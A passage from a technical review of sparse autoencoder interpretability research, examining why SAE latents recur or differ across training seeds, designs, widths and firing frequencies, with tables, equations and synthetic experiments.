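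Even if dictionaries are incomplete, there could still be one true list of features, which a large enough dictionary might recover. But larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination of colour and shape its own latent, so that only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution, even though it adds no information and hides the model's separate representations of colour and shape.

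To test whether real latents combine features in this way, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and was trained on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, with about four latents active per direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that the latents of large dictionaries are partly combinations of those in small ones.

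The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the latents are not simply sums of meta-latents. Researchers also choose a meta-SAE's size and sparsity level, so there is no more reason to consider its units atomic than the latents it breaks down. The experiment shows that latents can be composite, but it does not identify their ultimate components.

Composite latents can recur across seeds. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine above 0.7. These dictionaries were highly reproducible at a fixed size, but changing the size changed which concepts they split and which they combined.

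### How the recipe changes the stable share

Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAE designs on GPT-2's layer 7, with 16,384 latents in every SAE. The table shows a selection of their results.

| SAE design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Run-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
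| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

At similar sparsity, TopK's run-specific share is about 30 times ReLU's, but TopK reconstructs the activations much better. BatchTopK gives almost the same results as TopK, which suggests that the hard limit on active latents matters more than whether it applies to each token or to a whole batch. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$, is more stable than TopK but reconstructs slightly less well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that extra constraints of this kind reduce the number of nearly equivalent solutions.

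SAEs with similar reconstruction quality can have different shares of stable latents, so better reconstruction does not have to mean less stability. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents explains almost the same variance as the TopK SAE with 32, but has many more stable latents. The JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents matches the reconstruction of the TopK SAE with 80, but has about a third as many run-specific latents. The SAEs in each pair differ in sparsity, so these are not clean comparisons.

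In TopK SAEs, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 improves reconstruction and lowers the stable share at every step. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap at higher $k$ on Pythia. A plausible reason is that an SAE with more active latents can split the same part of an activation vector among several of them in many ways with little effect on the error, so the starting weights have more influence on which latents it learns.

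Very small dictionaries are at the other extreme. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to sort the sentences that reasoning models write into types of reasoning step. To test consistency across seeds, they trained an SAE with 15 latents, at most three active per sentence, on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. They used five seeds and matched the latents of every pair of runs. On average, 93.3% of latents matched, with a range of 80% to 100%.

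Venhoff and colleagues attribute the agreement to the geometry of the activations. They also say that such a restricted dictionary has to learn the components that best explain the variance, so the SAE in effect groups sentences into clusters. A dictionary with only 15 directions in a space of thousands of dimensions has few alternative solutions, so training can be expected to repeat its result whether or not the model uses those 15 categories.

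### Why published estimates disagree

Published estimates of the overlap between two runs range from 30% to 94%. The table lists the main estimates and the conditions for each.

| Model and site | SAE design and width | What has to match | Latents with a counterpart in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, feedforward output | TopK, about 131,000 | encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Pythia-160M, feedforward output | TopK, 32,768 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
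| GPT-2, residual stream | TopK, 16,384 | decoder | 75% |
| Seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, sentence averages | TopK, 15 | paired directions | 93% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | ReLU, several widths | decoder | 94% |

The 75% is the mean reappearance probability from Gerasimov and colleagues. It is more comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42% than the 52% is, because the 52% counts only stable latents, which must recur in nearly every run.

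SAE design accounts for some of the gap. Paulo and Belrose cite two earlier works in which SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents, and they note that both used ReLU SAEs with fewer latents than their own. One is by Leask and colleagues, and the other is *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). In the latter, the seed changed the data samples as well as the starting weights, so SAEs can agree even when trained on different data samples. When Paulo and Belrose trained ReLU and gated SAEs on GPT-2, these also overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

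SAE design cannot explain the gap between two studies that trained TopK SAEs on the same model. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. At layer 7, 57% of their latents were stable and 10% were run-specific, whereas 35% of Paulo and Belrose's latents had no counterpart in eight other runs. Training budget does not explain the gap either, because Paulo and Belrose used eight billion tokens and Gerasimov and colleagues' standard budget was one billion. The remaining possible causes are differences in text, $k$, the encoder condition and the site in the model. The encoder condition must reduce the number of matches in Paulo and Belrose's study to some extent, although they found that encoder and decoder cosines are strongly correlated.

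The site where a dictionary is trained has no consistent effect on overlap between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for feedforward outputs than for the residual stream on GPT-2 and SmolLM, a small open model, but not on Pythia. They also found less overlap in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the run-specific share in GPT-2's residual stream fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10.

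The findings on width conflict. Paulo and Belrose report less overlap as SAEs get larger. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the width from 16,384 to 65,536 at nine combinations of model and layer. The stable share was lower at the largest width than at the smallest in seven of the nine, consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding, but the run-specific share rose in five and fell in four. In Pythia, the stable share rose from 42% to 63% at layer 4 but fell from 51% to 32% at layer 7, where the run-specific share rose from 10% to 47% when the width went from 32,768 to 65,536.

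Small differences between these figures are weak evidence. For GPT-2's layer 7 at 16,384 latents, 45% of latents were stable and 8% were run-specific in this comparison, versus 52% and 10% in the comparison of designs. A wider dictionary may also raise or lower agreement, since agreement in Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments was lower when the dictionary was either too small or too large.

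The low Llama figure is only weak evidence that larger models have less reproducible latents. Paulo and Belrose scaled the number of latents with the length of the activation vector, so the result doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of SAE width. Gemma 2 2B is much larger than GPT-2, yet its SAEs were more stable at every layer and width tried in the comparison across nine settings.

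Estimates of recurrence can also differ because of training length. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* warns that, with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while decoder similarity is still close to that of random dictionaries. SAEs that reconstruct equally well may therefore differ in how closely their decoders match those from other seeds.

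### Whether a common core survives every good recipe

Those who think recurring latents belong to the model can reply that, even if the training recipe changes how many latents are stable, some latents may appear under every good recipe, and those would belong to the model. This claim is testable only if "good" is defined independently of whether a recipe finds the common latents. The obvious criterion is reconstruction quality at a given sparsity.

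The share of latents that are stable under each recipe limits how large a common core can be. At roughly equal sparsity, 81% of ReLU latents are stable but only 52% of TopK latents are. Any ReLU latent that every TopK run closely recovered would have a stable TopK counterpart, so at least a third of the stable ReLU latents fall outside any common core, unless several of them share a counterpart. ReLU's worse reconstruction could justify excluding it, but JumpReLU with 93 active latents and TopK with 80 explain equal variance, and by the same reasoning at least a sixth of the stable JumpReLU latents fall outside the core. So recurrence under a single recipe is not enough to place a latent in the core.

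These are upper bounds, so they leave room for a core of thousands of latents, and there is some evidence that one exists. In the 1,536-latent SAE of Leask and colleagues, 879 latents have a close counterpart in the 768-latent SAE. Many directions therefore survive a halving of the dictionary, although several of them may share one counterpart. The stable share also collapsed in the control on an untrained GPT-2, which shows that the recipe alone does not produce the agreement.

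Gerasimov and colleagues found that a dictionary does not need most run-specific latents. They pooled the latents of several TopK SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE of the usual size from those that recurred most often. After brief further training on about two million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. An SAE built from the least frequently recurring latents did worse than one given the same training from random weights. This counts against the idea that all decompositions are equally useful. However, some latents drifted towards less recurrent directions during the further training, which suggests that the loss itself favours some run-specific directions. All the source SAEs used the same recipe, so the experiment does not show that other designs would find the same latents.

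The direct test would be to look for one design's stable latents in SAEs of other designs and widths with comparable reconstruction. A latent that also appeared in those SAEs would be a much stronger candidate for a feature of the model than one that recurred only across seeds. It could still be composite, because every good recipe favors sparsity. If giving "blue square" its own latent makes the code sparser, many recipes may do so.

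Venhoff and colleagues used their 15 latents only to classify reasoning steps, even though the latents' directions were highly reproducible. They optimised separate vectors to induce each type of step in the base model, on the grounds that SAEs find directions that explain variance, which do not necessarily have causal effects.

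## The view that run-specific latents redescribe a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that run-specific latents often cover the same subspace in different runs, even though their individual directions differ. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart that passes through the origin. On this view, several of the model's features lie in one subspace, which many different sets of directions cover equally well. The model determines the subspace, and each SAE learns one of these sets depending on its training seed.

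### One plane, many sets of directions

Two SAEs can reconstruct every point in the same plane without having any matching latents. In a plane through the origin of GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space, an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point, because latent activations cannot be negative and two directions reach only the wedge between them. If one run places its directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, every point lies between two neighbouring directions of each run, so both SAEs reconstruct it exactly with at most two active latents. But each direction in one run is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other, a cosine of 0.5, so no latent has a match at the 0.7 threshold.

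If the activations are spread evenly over the sheet, a TopK SAE's training objective does not favor either arrangement. The uniqueness theorem of Song and colleagues does not apply, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

This two-dimensional picture is too simple to produce large numbers of run-specific latents. The threshold allows a gap of about 46 degrees, so four evenly spaced directions are enough to match every direction in the plane. If each run placed four latents this way, all of them would count as stable, even though their directions depended entirely on the seed. Latents can therefore recur under a cosine threshold because they densely cover a small region.

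The chance of a match falls quickly as the subspace's dimension increases. A random direction matches a given one about 25% of the time in a plane, 15% of the time in three dimensions and less than 1% of the time in ten. For a latent to reappear in at most 5% of runs, its subspace must have more than a few dimensions, or each run must have very few latents in it.

### How many dimensions the run-specific latents fill

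Gerasimov and colleagues measured the size of the region with a quantity called effective rank. They took the decoder directions of one SAE's run-specific latents as the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly the set extends along each of a series of perpendicular axes. The effective rank is

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

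If $r$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $r$. An axis with little weight adds little to the effective rank, so two axes with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

A matrix with few columns cannot have a high rank, so a fair comparison needs sets of equal size. The researchers drew 50 random subsamples from each larger set, each the size of the smallest set, and averaged the results.

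| Latents in the set | Effective rank as a share of 768 | Approximate dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Reappearance probability at most 0.01 | 0.59 | 450 |
| Reappearance probability at most 0.05 | 0.65 | 500 |
| Reappearance probability at least 0.95 | 0.81 | 620 |
| Reappearance probability at least 0.99 | 0.80 | 620 |

The run-specific sets have an effective rank 20–27% below that of the stable sets, and the latents that recur least fill the smallest region. Even random directions score below 1 on this scale, because chance makes their singular values unequal. For example, 768 random directions in 768 dimensions score about 0.80. The stable latents may therefore be spread over nearly the whole space, depending on the size of the matched sets.

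Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the lower rank may come from the model's attention layers, whose outputs other researchers have found to concentrate in relatively few directions. They did not test this and left finding the responsible components to future work.

The run-specific latents fill a smaller region than the stable ones, but 450 to 500 dimensions is still about 60% of the activation space. In the main setting, an SAE has about 1,600 run-specific latents, or three to four for each effective dimension. Random directions in a space that large almost never reach a cosine of 0.7, so directions that training left undetermined would hardly ever recur. This fits the low reappearance probabilities better than the plane does. The region's size also weakens the claim of a shared subspace, since two regions this large in the same space will overlap a great deal whatever caused each SAE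 to fill them.

### Whether every run fills the same region

If the region is shared, knowing where one SAE's run-specific latents lie should help find those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate run-specific latents from all the others, using only the 768 entries of each latent's decoder direction. Logistic regression multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They applied the weights learned on one SAE to the decoder directions of another.

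The F1 score hardly changed. F1 combines the share of flagged latents that are run-specific with the share of run-specific latents that the classifier flags. With enough SAEs to estimate the labels well, F1 levelled off at about 0.73 when "run-specific" meant no match in any other run, and at about 0.67 when it meant a reappearance probability of at most 0.1. For comparison, flagging every latent would score about 0.18 if a tenth of them were run-specific.

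The classifier result shows that run-specific directions tend to lean the same way, as they would if they filled part of a cone. This is slightly different from filling a subspace, because a subspace contains the opposite of each of its directions, and a linear score that is high for one direction is low for its opposite. The tendency also has many exceptions. If precision and recall were both 0.7, the classifier would miss three in ten run-specific latents.

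A classifier that uses decoder directions works only within one model and layer, because the entries of a direction have no meaning elsewhere. Lim and colleagues instead predict stability from six summary statistics of each latent, and their classifier transfers to larger models and to another model family. Instability must therefore have causes that are common across models, so a latent's location in one model's activation space cannot fully explain it.

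Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the subspaces directly. They took the $r$ strongest singular directions of the run-specific set in SAE $a$, projected the run-specific set of SAE $s$ onto them, and measured how much of its squared length survived:

$$\text{EV}^{(a\to s)}(r) = \frac{\lVert P^{(a)}(r)\,X^{(s)} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{(s)} \rVert_F^2}.$$

Here $X^{(s)}$ holds the decoder directions of the set in SAE $s$, and $P^{(a)}(r)$ projects onto the subspace learned from SAE $a$. A value of 1 would mean the whole set lies inside that subspace. For each $r$, the singular directions of SAE $s$ itself give the best possible value. Directions from another seed did almost as well, for both run-specific and stable latents.

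The evidence lacks a comparison with a subspace that has no special connection to run-specific latents. A random subspace of 384 dimensions captures half the squared length of any set of directions on average, so a high value at large $r$ is weak evidence that run-specific latents share a special subspace. All the SAEs were also fitting the same activations, which vary far more along some axes than others, so their decoder directions would favour the high-variance axes even if the runs had nothing else in common. If the main axes of the activations, or a sample of stable latents, captured the other seed's run-specific set equally well, the shared subspace would reflect only the overall shape of the activations.

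Subspace agreement needs a baseline because it is an easier test to pass than direction-by-direction matching. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank tests of similarity between models by strength, calling one test stronger than another if every pair that passes the first also passes the second. Two sets of latents with the same directions span the same subspace, but the reverse does not hold. SAEs that fail to match direction by direction may still agree on subspaces, but this agreement reveals something about the model only if unrelated dictionaries would fail the subspace test.

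### A synthetic model with a known plane

To find out whether a shared subspace is enough to make latents irreproducible, Gerasimov and colleagues built data with known features. The activation space has 32 dimensions and there are 100 true features, stacked as the rows of a matrix:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} D \\ UV \end{bmatrix}.$$

The 80 rows of $D$ are generic directions in the full space. The other 20 features are the rows of $UV$, and they all lie in the plane spanned by $v_1$ and $v_2$, the two rows of $V$. Each row of $U$ gives one feature's coordinates in that plane. For example, the row (0.6, 0.8) produces the feature $0.6v_1 + 0.8v_2$.

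Each data point is the sum of eight features, all at strength one. If the features are drawn uniformly without replacement, 16% of the points contain no feature from the plane, 34% contain exactly one and half contain two or more. When a point has six generic features and two from the plane, the sum of those two is another point in the plane, and an SAE can reconstruct it with any two latents that lie in the plane on either side of it. The total is still eight active latents, so the sparsity limit does not favour the true pair. Points with one feature from the plane do favour the true directions, because a substitute pair would need a ninth latent.

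When TopK SAEs were trained on these data from several seeds, the generic features reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true directions. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly. The same difference appeared at other subspace dimensions and sparsity levels. The latents learned for the plane also had a lower effective rank than the other latents, and their subspaces were clearly more similar across seeds than a random baseline.

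The experiment therefore shows that individual features crowded into a small subspace can be hard to reproduce even when the SAEs share the subspace. The result does not exactly fit a rotated basis, however. If every run scattered 20 learned latents over the plane, more than 99% of them would have a match within 46 degrees. The reappearance probability was only 0.25, which suggests that many of these latents point partly out of the plane, either because they mix directions in the plane with other features or because they were of little use to the SAE. A probability of 0.25 would also have put these latents in the unlabelled middle group of the GPT-2 analysis.

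The data contain enough information to find the true directions in the plane, at least in part. Suppose a data point contains seven generic features and one feature $g$ from the plane, and the SAE reconstructs the generic part correctly but uses its own latent $\hat{g}$ in place of $g$. The reconstruction error is then $g - \hat{g}$, so adding $\hat{g}$ back gives $g$. For example, if $g = (1, 0)$ and $\hat{g} = (0.8, 0.6)$ in plane coordinates, the error is $(0.2, -0.6)$, and adding $\hat{g}$ gives $(1, 0)$.

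Gerasimov and colleagues computed this corrected vector for every example with exactly one active unstable latent. They clustered the vectors with k-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centres, and replaced the unstable decoder directions with the cluster centres. The new directions were much closer to the true features in the plane, and the generic features barely changed.

They present this as a diagnostic, and it depends on conditions that a language model does not meet. They set the number of clusters using the known number of features in the plane. The correction works only if the rest of the reconstruction is nearly exact, which it is not in the GPT-2 SAEs. Since run-specific latents contribute little to reconstruction, the error from everything else could easily outweigh the difference between $g$ and $\hat{g}$. Even in the synthetic case, freezing the corrected directions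 and retraining the encoder did not improve explained variance, so the true directions gave the SAE no advantage under its own objective.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

The synthetic model assumes that some features share a subspace, and language models do seem to represent some concepts this way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour, in the layer 19 activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for each concept lie along a smooth, curved, low-dimensional shape, or manifold. The days of the week, for example, form a ring. Moving the activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens towards "Thursday" changed Llama's predictions smoothly, so the shape influences the output.

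An SAE can capture the subspace containing such a shape with a small, fixed group of latents that are all active together, or it can tile the shape with latents that each respond to one stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution, in SAEs of five designs. Many overlapping latents shared each manifold, and the variance they explained levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the dimension of the space containing the manifold. For calendar years, most SAEs had latents for the final digit, active every ten years, and others that tracked the decade.

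Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains instability across seeds, because several bases or tilings can represent the same shape equally well. They offer this as an interpretation of earlier findings, and their main experiments vary the design, width and sparsity of the SAEs rather than the seed. The cosine threshold is again a problem for this explanation when the shape is simple, because latents from different tilings would count as stable. If seven latents tile a ring evenly, any shifted tiling has a direction within 26 degrees of each of them, which is a cosine of at least 0.9. Only manifolds that occupy more dimensions, or latents that mix several concepts, could account for latents that almost never recur.

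Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why one concept can take up so many latents. Suppose a concept fills a region with $d$ dimensions, its activations have length $t$, and the SAE can use only $k < d$ latents on it at once. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the number of directions must grow at least in proportion to

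$$(t/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}.$$

With one active latent, halving the permitted error doubles this bound for a two-dimensional concept and multiplies it by 16 for a five-dimensional one. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a basis of $d$ directions is enough.

They also prove that the L1 penalty favors extra directions even when a basis would be enough. For a vector of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular directions, the activations sum to 1.41 if the SAE builds it from both, but only 1 if the dictionary has a direction along the vector itself. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs.

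ReLU SAEs were the most stable design on GPT-2, although this pressure might be expected to make them less reproducible. Dense coverage may explain this, since the more directions each run places in a small subspace, the more likely each is to have a neighbour in another run. The L1 penalty may also favour some bases over others, because it penalises total activation, which changes when a basis is rotated if the data are unevenly spread. TopK has no such penalty. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

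### Image networks that agree only on groups of units

The distinction between shared directions and shared subspaces is older than SAEs. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts and asked whether they had learned the same units. All four reached about 59% accuracy. The researchers matched units by how strongly their activations correlated over the same images. In the first layer, 17% of one network's units had no match in another network with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37% in the second layer and 92% in the fourth.

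Li and colleagues suggested that networks might use different numbers of units for the same subspace. If one network uses six units for a subspace of human faces and another uses five, one-to-one matching leaves one unit unmatched even though both networks represent faces. They found groups of this kind, such as four second-layer units in one network and three in another that all responded to green objects.

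They also tested the idea more systematically by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in another, with an L1 penalty to keep most weights at zero. On average, the predictions used 4.7 units for each first-layer unit and 2.5 for each second-layer unit. In the second layer, they were nearly as accurate as those of an unpenalised mapping, and in the first they were somewhat worse. Some features therefore recurred across networks only as small groups of units. From the third layer on, the mapping predicted poorly even without the penalty, so the evidence for shared subspaces comes from the layers where one-to-one matching already worked best.

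This test is more demanding than the subspace overlap measured on SAEs, because a handful of units must be enough. It is also harder because the networks themselves differed, whereas SAEs with different seeds are all trained on the same model.

*PhysSAE* (2026) offers a closer parallel from another field. It applied SAEs to physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation. Three SAEs trained on the same network matched poorly, with a mean cosine of about 0.35, but a measure of how narrowly causal effects are localised stayed stable when the networks were retrained. *PhysSAE* treats the dictionaries as equally valid decompositions of one space. However, the first result comes from retraining the SAEs and the second from retraining the networks, and neither compares the subspaces that the SAEs cover.

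### Rotated bases or different selections

Run-specific latents could fall in the same region every time without being different bases for it. The region might hold a very large number of separate features, each with its own direction, with room in each SAE for only a few. Different runs would then select different features, but the latents would still share a region, a classifier would still transfer between seeds, and the singular subspaces would still overlap. If each run chose its 1,600 run-specific latents at random, the region would need to hold about 32,000 features for the average latent to recur only 5% of the time. That is a large number, but the vocabulary of GPT-2 alone has about 50,000 tokens.

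If runs learn different bases for the same subspace, a run-specific latent has meaning only as part of a group. If they instead learn different features, the latent may be a good unit on its own that most runs lacked the capacity to learn, as we would expect if recurring latents belong to the model.

A regression like that of Li and colleagues could help to distinguish these accounts. Under the first account, the activations of a few latents in one SAE should predict those of a run-specific latent in another. This requires the 450-dimensional region to consist of many small subspaces, and we cannot tell from the pooled effective rank whether it does. Decoder cosines are unlikely to reveal which latents share a subspace, because latents that span a subspace can be perpendicular, and latents that tile different parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. When Bhalla and colleagues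 tried five measures for grouping the latents of three known manifolds, decoder cosine failed, while measures of which latents were active together produced clear groups.

Some evidence suggests that run-specific latents lie in directions that the training loss only weakly constrains. Gerasimov and colleagues changed the reconstruction loss so that errors along low-variance directions counted for more. Increasing this weight reduced the run-specific share but also substantially reduced explained variance. If two bases both reconstructed a subspace exactly, their reconstruction losses would stay equal under any such reweighting. The result fits better with a loss that distinguishes only weakly between solutions in low-variance directions, which could cause either rotated bases or different selections.

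Ghosh and colleagues think the geometric findings reconcile the disagreement between seeds with earlier work by Lan and colleagues, who found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues describe their analysis as evidence for one concrete mechanism that produces unstable latents, and say it does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

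In the abstract of the conference version, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend cross-seed stability as a practical filter for faithful latents. This also conflicts with the mechanism, because if run-specific latents jointly cover real structure in the model, filtering them out one by one also removes that structure from the analysis.

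## Firing frequency, activation magnitude and amount of training

Infrequent firing is a simpler explanation for run-specific latents than a shared subspace. Training adjusts a latent's decoder direction only on tokens where the latent is active, so a rarely active latent learns its direction from few examples and may end up with different directions in two runs. The most frequent latents recur and the rarest do not, but between these extremes frequency predicts recurrence poorly. Longer training has removed only part of the disagreement between runs.

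### Recurrence across the frequency range

Paulo and Belrose counted how often each latent in one of their nine Pythia-160M SAEs was active over 10 million tokens of the Pile, the text collection they had trained it on. They compared these counts with the number of other SAEs that contained a counterpart. The most frequent latents had a counterpart in all eight, and the least frequent had none. Among the remaining latents, many without counterparts were active more often than those that recurred in every run, and firing frequency tended to fall as the average cosine similarity between partners rose.

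Song and colleagues found a steadier relation in the TopK SAEs they trained on Pythia's residual stream. They paired the latents of two runs and sorted the pairs by firing frequency.

| Active tokens per million | Pairs | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
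| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The mean cosine rises from each row to the next, but the first and last rows contain only 1% of the pairs. Each row covers about a 22-fold range of frequencies, so a latent in the fourth row is typically active hundreds of times as often as one in the second. The mean cosines of these two rows differ by only 0.15, which is less than the spread within either row. Based on the counts, means and standard deviations in the table, the frequency row accounts for only about 6% of the variance in cosine. Rare latents are somewhat less likely to have a close counterpart, but frequency is a weak predictor of whether a latent has one.

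Part of the upward trend also comes from how Song and colleagues assign a frequency to a pair. They use the lower of the two latents' frequencies as a conservative estimate of the activity the pair shares. A pair of close counterparts has about a 50% chance of lying above the dictionary's median because their frequencies are similar, while a pair of unrelated latents has only a 25% chance because their frequencies are independent. Poor matches would therefore be concentrated in the low-frequency rows even if frequency had no influence on matching. Paulo and Belrose avoid this problem by using the frequency in a single SAE, which may be one reason their relation is less regular. Their test for a counterpart is also stricter, and a frequent latent can fail it because of its encoder row alone.

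Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments suggest why a frequent latent might fail to recur. In those experiments, common groups of features received a disproportionate share of the latents, so they are the most likely to have the near-copies that make runs disagree. Rare groups received too few latents. Agreement could therefore be highest at intermediate frequencies. This would fit some of Paulo and Belrose's results, but it does not explain why the most frequent latents recur in every run.

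### How many latents of each kind are active on a token

Gerasimov and colleagues measured firing frequency on held-out text. In their main GPT-2 setting, stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, about 2.4 times the 0.18% for run-specific latents. Each token activates 64 of the 16,384 latents, so the average latent is active on 0.39% of tokens. Stable latents therefore fire only slightly more often than average, while run-specific latents fire less than half as often as average.

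Multiplying the number of latents in each group by the group's mean frequency gives the number active on a typical token:

| Group | Latents | Mean firing frequency | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 8,552 | 0.44% | about 38 |
| Run-specific | 1,606 | 0.18% | about 3 |
| Neither label | 6,226 | 0.38% | about 23 |

The last row is 64 minus the other two, since the three groups must add up to 64. All per-token figures are approximations from reported means. The smaller groups in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of widths would give about 32 stable and 2 run-specific latents per token.

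The latents without a label have an implied mean firing frequency of about 0.38% with either set of sizes. They are active almost as often as the stable latents but recur less reliably. If recurrence rose smoothly with frequency, their mean should be well below that of the stable latents. Low frequency seems to be mainly a feature of the latents that almost never recur.

Frequencies probably vary widely around these means within each group. In the Pythia dictionary of Song and colleagues, 20 of 16,384 latents are active per token, so the average latent is active on about 1,200 tokens per million. However, 78% of the pairs in their table fall below that average, because a small number of very frequent latents raise it. If frequencies in GPT-2's dictionary are similarly skewed, most stable latents are active on fewer than 0.44% of tokens, and many are rarer than the average run-specific latent.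 Some rare latents recur in nearly every run, so rarity alone cannot identify run-specific latents.

### Activation magnitude and token entropy

Activation magnitude is a latent's mean activation over the tokens where it is active. Decoder directions have length one, so this is the average length of the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues found that very large magnitudes are more common among stable latents. This difference is separate from the difference in frequency, because the measure ignores tokens where the latent is inactive.

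Magnitude has a large effect on the training loss. Suppose an SAE reconstructs a token with a remaining error $r = h - \hat{h}$, and latent $i$ is active with strength $z_i$. Removing the latent changes the squared error from $\lVert r \rVert^2$ to

$$\lVert r + z_i d_i \rVert^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 + 2 z_i\, r \cdot d_i + z_i^2.$$

If the error has almost no component along $d_i$, removing latent $i$ raises the loss by about $z_i^2$. A latent that fires as often as another but twice as strongly therefore reduces the loss about four times as much. The stable latents in the upper tail may account for a large part of the reconstruction, even though the two groups' frequencies differ by only a factor of 2.4.

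Gerasimov and colleagues also measured the variety of tokens on which each latent is active. They counted how often each vocabulary entry $v$ appeared among a latent's active tokens, converted the counts to proportions $\pi_i(v)$, and computed the entropy

$$H_i = -\sum_v \pi_i(v) \log \pi_i(v).$$

A latent active only on the word "often" has an entropy of zero, while one active on 20 tokens with equal frequency has an entropy of $\log 20 \approx 3.0$. Entropy is distinct from frequency, since a latent for "the" would fire very often but have almost no entropy.

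Both groups had one cluster of low entropy values and one of high values, but run-specific latents were more concentrated at low entropies. The triggers for run-specific latents ranged from punctuation and formatting marks to short fragments of words, while those for stable latents ranged from single words and close synonyms to concepts that text can express in many ways. The comparison does not match the groups on frequency, which matters for the rarest latents, because a latent with only ten active tokens in the evaluation text cannot have an entropy above $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. For an average run-specific latent, with about 1,800 active tokens per million, this limit is too high to explain the difference.

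### Whether frequency causes recurrence

Frequency could cause recurrence by giving a latent more training. For one token, the gradient of the squared error with respect to a decoder direction is

$$\frac{\partial \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\partial d_i} = -2 z_i\,(h - \hat{h}).$$

The training signal to a latent is zero when the latent is inactive and otherwise grows with its activation. Latents that fire often and strongly therefore receive a larger total signal than those that fire rarely and weakly.

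At their average frequencies in GPT-2, however, neither run-specific nor stable latents lack examples. Gerasimov and colleagues use 8,192 tokens in each training step. An average run-specific latent is active on about 15 of them and an average stable latent on about 36, so both receive a gradient at practically every step. A latent active on 20 tokens per million would receive a gradient only about once every six steps. The total signal is also an imperfect predictor of how far the weights move, because Adam, the optimiser that Paulo and Belrose used, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients.

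The rarest latents may also differ between runs because of how training treats dead latents. Gerasimov and colleagues mark a latent as dead after more than 20 consecutive inactive batches, or about 164,000 tokens. A latent for something that occurs on fewer than about six tokens per million will often reach this limit, and the auxiliary loss for dead latents may then move it towards an unrelated direction. No experiment has isolated this effect.

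Frequency could also matter because an SAE has a limited number of latents. The best evidence comes from synthetic data in which Song and colleagues set the frequencies themselves. The true features were random directions, divided into groups that differed systematically only in how often they appeared. The SAEs recovered the common groups better, so frequency must have caused the difference.

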